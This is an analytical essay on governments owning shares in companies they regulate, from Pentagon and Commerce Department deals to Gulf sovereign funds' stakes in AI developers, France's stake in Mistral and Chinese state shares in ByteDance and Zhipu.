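MP Materials mines rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in missiles and electric cars. China dominates the supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of MP's preferred shares, which pay a 7% dividend. It also promised that for ten years MP would receive at least $110 a kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the market price at the time. The Pentagon guaranteed minimum yearly earnings of $140 million from a magnet plant that MP had not yet built.

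The Pentagon directly underwrote MP's profit while holding shares in the company, but it can't have done so to make money on those shares. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays MP an extra $50 a kilogram, or $50 million on 1,000 metric tons. As the owner of 15% of the company, it gets back at most $7.5 million of that. It wanted a supply of magnets that China couldn't cut off. It agreed to the shares and the guarantee in the same contract, so neither led to the other.

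The price guarantee creates a larger conflict of interest than the shares do. As long as the market price is below $110 a kilogram, a $10 rise doesn't increase MP's income, because the Pentagon pays $10 less. The shares therefore gain little, but the Pentagon saves $10 million on 1,000 metric tons. This gives it a reason to favor tariffs or other rules that make rare earths more expensive, which would raise carmakers' costs. If the government promised to buy a minimum amount of computing or AI services, that promise could likewise affect its judgment more than a 5% stake would.

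The government hasn't protected MP from competitors. In January 2026 it agreed to buy 10% of a rival, USA Rare Earth, and MP's shares fell 8.8% on the news, according to Schaeffer's. An owner would do this if it cared more about the supply of rare earths than about MP's profits.

Lincicome sees favoritism in the Pentagon's treatment of L3Harris, a defense company. Three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business, L3Harris won two contracts that it called its largest to date. That could be favoritism, but the military wanted more missiles, which would explain both the investment and the contracts.

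### U.S. Steel's plant in Illinois

Trump threatened to use the golden share to save jobs in Illinois, a case Bruenig cites in defense of public ownership, but he did not issue a formal veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November and concentrate on two other plants. It planned to keep paying the workers. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Lutnick then told the company's chief executive, Dave Burritt, that Trump was invoking the golden share to keep the plant running. U.S. Steel reversed its decision on 19 September and said it would supply slabs to the plant "indefinitely" (AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025)). According to TribLive, the White House later said it had blocked the move "with the threat" of the golden share.

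Nippon Steel's shareholders, who are entitled to all the profits, bore the cost. The company would have kept paying the workers anyway, so Trump was protecting the plant's future and the administration's promise about steel jobs more than the workers' immediate pay.

It isn't clear how much the decision cost. In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City, citing customer demand for steel. The administration's tariffs on imported steel had helped create that demand.

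A golden share in an AI company would work just as quickly. Burritt gave in within about two weeks of announcing the plan, which supports Bruenig's point about speed. But the Granite City case shows only that a president will use such a share to protect jobs that voters can see.

### A share of profits from nuclear reactors

The Westinghouse deal is the closest in the portfolio to the situation Sanders and Schneier describe, because a federal agency decides whether the company's products are safe enough to use. Under the deal, announced in October 2025, the Commerce Department is to arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors and help them get permits and approvals. In return, the government gets a claim on 20% of the company's profits above $17.5 billion (Washington Examiner's *List*).

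The government gets nothing from this claim until Westinghouse has done very well, so it has more reason to want rapid expansion than steady profits. If the safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, delayed the reactors by several years, the payments would come later and might never come. The contract that gives the government a share of the profits also commits one of its departments to helping with the permits.

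But in May 2025, five months before the Westinghouse deal, Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. He also dismissed one of its members in June. The government already wanted reactors built quickly before it had any claim on the profits, so faster approvals now wouldn't prove that the claim had caused them. The dismissal may be more important, given how much regulators' independence mattered in the European telephone study.

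### Payments for chip sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses. The deal gave the government no shares. The Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* describes it as a cut of sales in return for lifting controls that were meant to protect national security.

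A cut of revenue can give the government a larger financial interest in a company's sales than a stake of the same percentage would. Suppose a chip sells for $10,000 and half of that is profit before the payment to the government. The government's 15% cut is $1,500, or 30% of the $5,000 profit, so it would need to own 30% of the company to gain as much from the sale as a shareholder. At a 25% cut, the payment would equal the gain from a 50% stake.

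The administration's first deal with Nvidia covered the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The next month the Commerce Department, which had usually refused licenses for such sales, began reviewing applications case by case, subject to conditions such as a limit on the number of chips. The government planned to collect the money through a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. A direct charge would have been vulnerable in court because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and another law forbids fees for export licenses.

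The government thus allowed more sales of a restricted product as its own cut increased, as the Sanders–Schneier argument would predict. But the money probably wasn't the main reason. The administration had said in July 2025 that it would license the H20, weeks before the companies agreed to pay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales, and David Sacks argued that without them China would become less dependent on American technology. The United States and China were also negotiating over rare earths, which China had restricted. Still, Trump mentioned the benefit to taxpayers when he announced the H200 decision, so the revenue was at least part of the case for it.

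The 15% deal brought in very little at first. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, and the company sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

This is the most relevant American case for AI policy because the restrictions, which officials considered a matter of security, apply to the chips used to train and run AI models. It also shows that a government can gain a financial interest in relaxing such restrictions without owning any of the company.

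### Supporters and critics

Supporters think the public should get something back when it helps a company. The White House told CTech that Trump was getting "the best bargain for the American taxpayer". Senator Sanders also backed the Intel deal in August 2025, arguing that taxpayers who fund grants deserve a return if the company does well. Intel's case gives this view some support. According to 龙, Intel executives said they would have had to cut investment sharply without money from the government, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. But the government could have provided its part of the money through the grants it had already promised, without taking a stake.

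Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, has called the stakes "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Apart from Intel, the investments have earned little, Lincicome writes, and several were trading below the government's purchase price in early August. Lincicome also expects the Intel gain to remain unrealized, because private investors would leave if the government began to sell. The Commerce Department has been free to sell its unescrowed Intel shares since late August 2026, but only through large public offerings. The department has not published an exit plan, as the Treasury did for GM.

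Cato's writers also object to how the government chooses companies. Investors may see a competitor without federal backing as riskier, so it has to pay more to raise money. Lincicome notes that Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm has invested in Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that received Pentagon support. DeHaven's *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (2026) opposes a defense bill that would give the Pentagon clear authority to hold stakes. Lincicome would rather have Congress set terms for selling them. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* predicts lawsuits if Trump regularly demands shares in return for contracts, permits or licenses, and the Intel deal has already led to one.

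Both sides rely on about a year of evidence, most of it from one presidency and during a boom in AI shares. The government also bought into companies it already wanted to help, so we would expect it to treat them well even if it owned no shares. Few of these companies sell products that could harm the public in the way a reactor or an AI model might, so there is little chance to see whether the government relaxes safety rules for companies it has invested in.

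Other chipmakers would provide a fairer comparison. In August 2025 officials indicated that they weren't seeking shares in Micron or TSMC, which also had federal grants and were expanding in the United States. If the government finds customers and tariff relief for Intel but not for Micron over the next few years, its Intel shares will be a more convincing explanation for that help than they are now. Some Democrats are already considering how they would use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election (Mueller 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*). If a new president with different aims kept the shares, it would be easier to tell the effect of ownership from the effect of Trump.

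## State investors already holding shares in AI companies

The US federal government owns no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, but several foreign governments do. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have invested in the leading American developers since 2024. France's state investment bank owns part of Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, and Chinese state bodies hold shares in many domestic AI companies.

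### Funds from the Gulf and Singapore

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has shares in the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

The table lists the main purchases. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) is the source for the xAI entries. Most of the other entries come from announcements by the funds and companies, including QIA (2026), GIC (2026) and Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025).

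| State investor | Company | Known purchases |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Six, including the 2025 round at a $300 billion valuation and the $122 billion round of 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | February and May 2026, then more shares when the company listed in November |
| MGX | xAI | The $20 billion round of early 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 |
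| QIA | xAI | December 2024 |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026 |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion in early 2026 |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 |

Most announcements give the size of the whole funding round but not how much each fund invested. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, did disclose its investment in xAI, which was $3 billion. It described itself as a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI, and its shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. The merger valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, and $3 billion is about a quarter of one percent of that.

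MGX's stake in Anthropic is larger. MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). That price valued Anthropic at just under $1.8 trillion (CNA, 2026, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*). The gain alone is about 1.1% of that value, so MGX must own somewhat more than 1.1% of the company.

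### What the shares let them decide

All the state funds together couldn't elect a single director at Anthropic, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes and the trust elects most of the board.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that ordinary shares carry one vote each, while the company's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If nobody else has non-voting shares, the remaining investors own about 72% of the stock and share 49.9% of the votes. MGX, with 1.1% of the stock, would then have about 0.8% of the votes.

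The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and none of them is known to represent a state fund. No state investor is publicly known to hold a board seat at xAI either.

American law gives foreign funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases on security grounds. It can examine even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if the buyer also gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. MGX does take board seats in some companies, including TikTok's American joint venture, where it owns 15%. A federal shareholder in OpenAI wouldn't face this review.

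MGX has also ignored at least one company's wishes. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it asked investors not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic and xAI, Reuters reported. MGX joined that round and backed xAI two months later. Its investment chief considers the three companies distinct, with OpenAI strongest among consumers, Anthropic among businesses and xAI in robotics, Semafor reports. Stakes in three rivals would worry economists who study common ownership, though with around 1% of Anthropic's votes, MGX could hardly make it compete less.

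Besides the shares, the Gulf states' most visible gain has been data centers. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and several other companies, and Hancock expects it to cost around $30 billion. HUMAIN and xAI plan a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. These deals resemble Mubadala's joint venture with General Electric, but it's hard to show that owning shares led to them. HUMAIN agreed on the data center before it invested in xAI, and the Gulf also offers cheap energy and quick construction.

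### Anthropic's reasons for taking Gulf money

Anthropic was once more reluctant to accept money from authoritarian governments. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic declined Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar, which cites CNBC. A company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, but they carried no votes.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told employees in a message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He had previously argued that democracies should set the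 terms on which powerful AI arrives. However, he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its competitors without that money.

Amodei also explained in the message that an investor without votes could gain some soft power over a company that hoped for more of its money. He wanted purely financial investments and proposed to refuse if the investors asked for anything else. He said Anthropic still opposed building large AI training centers in the Gulf.

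Anthropic then raised money three times in nine months, and QIA took part each time. By Amodei's reasoning, the investors' influence should have been greatest just before each round. Their influence has probably fallen since Anthropic listed, because the company can now sell shares to anyone.

The journalist Sam Biddle thinks Abu Dhabi's investment in Anthropic has already compromised the company. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper urging the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objects that the paper never mentioned Abu Dhabi's shares. The omission is awkward, but the paper was mainly about China, and Biddle doesn't show that an investor asked Anthropic to leave the shares out.

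MGX has publicly endorsed Anthropic's safety work. It said the money from the May 2026 round would support research on safety and on how AI models reach their answers. But Anthropic announced the round in nearly the same words, so this doesn't show that MGX asks the company for safety. No Gulf or Singaporean fund is publicly known to have changed a decision about a model's release, testing or customers at Anthropic or any of the other American developers.

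### France and Mistral

France owns part of Mistral, an AI company that it also helps to regulate. Its state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's first funding round, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Bpifrance invested again in a €1.7 billion round in September 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). A year later it took part in a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. A fund backed by the European Union was one of the leading investors in that round, and Luxembourg also bought shares, according to The French Tech Journal (2026).

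In November 2023, five months after Bpifrance first invested in Mistral, EU governments and the European Parliament were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general AI models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. President Emmanuel Macron later complained that strict rules on such models would hold back European companies. Mistral had lobbied for gentler rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it.

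The French government tried to weaken the rules for an AI company it partly owned, as Sanders and Schneier would expect. But Germany and Italy took the same position without owning any part of Mistral. France also wanted a European competitor to OpenAI, which would explain both the investment and the lobbying. Bpifrance held a small stake in a company that investors then valued at a few hundred million euros, so the money at risk was trivial for the French state. The final law kept binding rules for general AI models.

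France's armed forces have since agreed to use Mistral's models. Varghese reports that Bpifrance, MGX and Mistral also plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, with priority access for Mistral. France has therefore helped Mistral mostly with customers and computing power, much as Washington has looked for customers for Intel.

### One percent and a board seat in China

The Chinese government owns small stakes in internet companies through what officials call special management shares. A state investor buys about 1% of a subsidiary that holds important licenses, and gets a board seat and power over certain decisions. These shares work much like golden shares, though they usually include a small claim on profits. The Communist Party proposed them in 2013 for state media companies, and officials later extended them to private internet platforms.

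ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best-known case. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which holds licenses for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. A fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, owned part of the buyer. The new shareholder appointed Wu Shugang, a former official of the regulator, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported that the subsidiary's rules gave this director a say in business strategy, mergers, the use of profits and the choice of top executives, as well as power over content.

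A similar state investor bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, in 2020. The investor can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2023, another state investor bought 1% of one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries. TikTok told American senators that ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary needed the state shareholder in order to obtain a news license, and that the arrangement had no effect on ByteDance's business abroad.

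The state paid about 2 million yuan, or $300,000, for the ByteDance shares. At that price the subsidiary was worth $30 million, while investors valued the whole group at well over $100 billion. If a new rule halved the subsidiary's value, the state would lose $150,000 on its shares, so it has almost no financial reason to regulate ByteDance leniently. In 2021 and 2022 Chinese regulators introduced rules and opened investigations that helped wipe out much of the market value of the country's internet companies.

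ByteDance and Alibaba are also major AI developers, and the Cyberspace Administration must register chatbots before they can open to the Chinese public. The regulator that approves the two companies' models is therefore also linked to the funds that hold shares in their subsidiaries. The OECD would advise against this arrangement because it gives one body the powers of an owner and a regulator. China created it to control what people see and read, and it seems to have made the government stricter about content rather than more lenient.

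### Cities that invest in AI

Chinese cities and provinces also buy shares to attract industry and earn a return. Zhipu, which develops large language models and began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, raised money from several of them in 2025.

| City | Investment in Zhipu in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hangzhou | More than 1 billion yuan, together with another investor |
| Zhuhai | 500 million yuan |
| Chengdu | 300 million yuan |
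| Shanghai | 1 billion yuan |

Together these investments came to about $390 million. Zhipu said it would use the Hangzhou money to serve businesses in the surrounding region. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and issued new shares, so any city that didn't buy more now owns a smaller percentage. Shanghai's state investors have also backed StepFun, another developer of large models.

Chinese government venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, invested $912 billion over a decade, according to City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*. That was nearly double what the EU spent on all its industrial policies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI companies these funds chose with those private funds chose.

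Private funds cluster in the richer coastal regions, while government funds invest in poorer regions too. The government funds also picked companies that had produced less software and so looked less promising, but these companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen.

The faster growth could mean that local officials are good at spotting neglected companies. But it's easier to grow quickly from a low base. A company that goes from two software products a year to four has grown by 100%, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by 50%, despite adding five times as many. Some companies may also have grown because the government became a customer or gave them data. In earlier work, three of the same economists found that Chinese facial recognition companies wrote more commercial software after winning police contracts that came with large amounts of data.

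Private funds tended to follow the government funds. Among AI companies with both kinds of investor, 71% received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a company looked weak and its local government had invested directly. Beraja and colleagues think the local government knows the company well, so outsiders can take its investment as a sign that the company is better than it looks.

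Private investors might also expect a company to do well because its local government owns part of it and could offer cheap land, public contracts or friendly inspectors. The private investment would look the same in either case. The study compares investments and growth, not how strictly officials treated the companies, so it can't show whether ownership led to gentler regulation. Stanford SCCEI adds that it's still unclear whether the results justify the money.

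### How these stakes compare with the American proposals

OpenAI's proposal would give the federal government a small stake, like MGX's, but the government would have much more power over the company's value. Suppose a new American safety rule lowered the value of a $1.8 trillion company by 10%. MGX, with 1.1%, would lose about $2 billion and could only lobby against the rule or sell its shares. The federal government, with 5%, would lose $9 billion and could withdraw the rule.

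MGX and the federal government would also differ in what they could offer the company. MGX can promise to invest in the next round, and Amodei thought the Gulf funds' influence would come from such promises. The federal government wouldn't need to promise new money, but it could still offer export licenses, contracts and lighter rules, as it can today.

China is the closer comparison for the owner-regulator conflict because the Chinese state both owns shares in AI developers and regulates them. But ByteDance's state shareholder has influence over the company and almost no money at stake, unlike the US government if it held a 5% non-voting stake in OpenAI, which would give it a financial interest without influence. The Chinese cities that invested in Zhipu have more to gain from profits, but the national internet regulator, not the cities, decides whether Zhipu may release a chatbot. China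 also has no independent courts or free press to expose a regulator who favors a company, so even a clear result from China might not apply to the United States.

France may be closer than either, since it is a democracy that owns a small part of a domestic AI company, Mistral, and votes on EU law. But Germany and Italy took the same position as France on the AI Act without owning any shares in Mistral.

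Some American governments already face a small version of the conflict. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that several of the biggest US public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing. State legislatures also write AI laws, as California's did in 2025. A pension plan's gain can reduce what a state has to pay toward its employees' retirement, which gives legislators a weak financial reason to care about it. If states whose pension plans own more AI shares later pass gentler AI laws than similar states, that evidence would be more relevant to the federal proposals than any from Abu Dhabi or Beijing.
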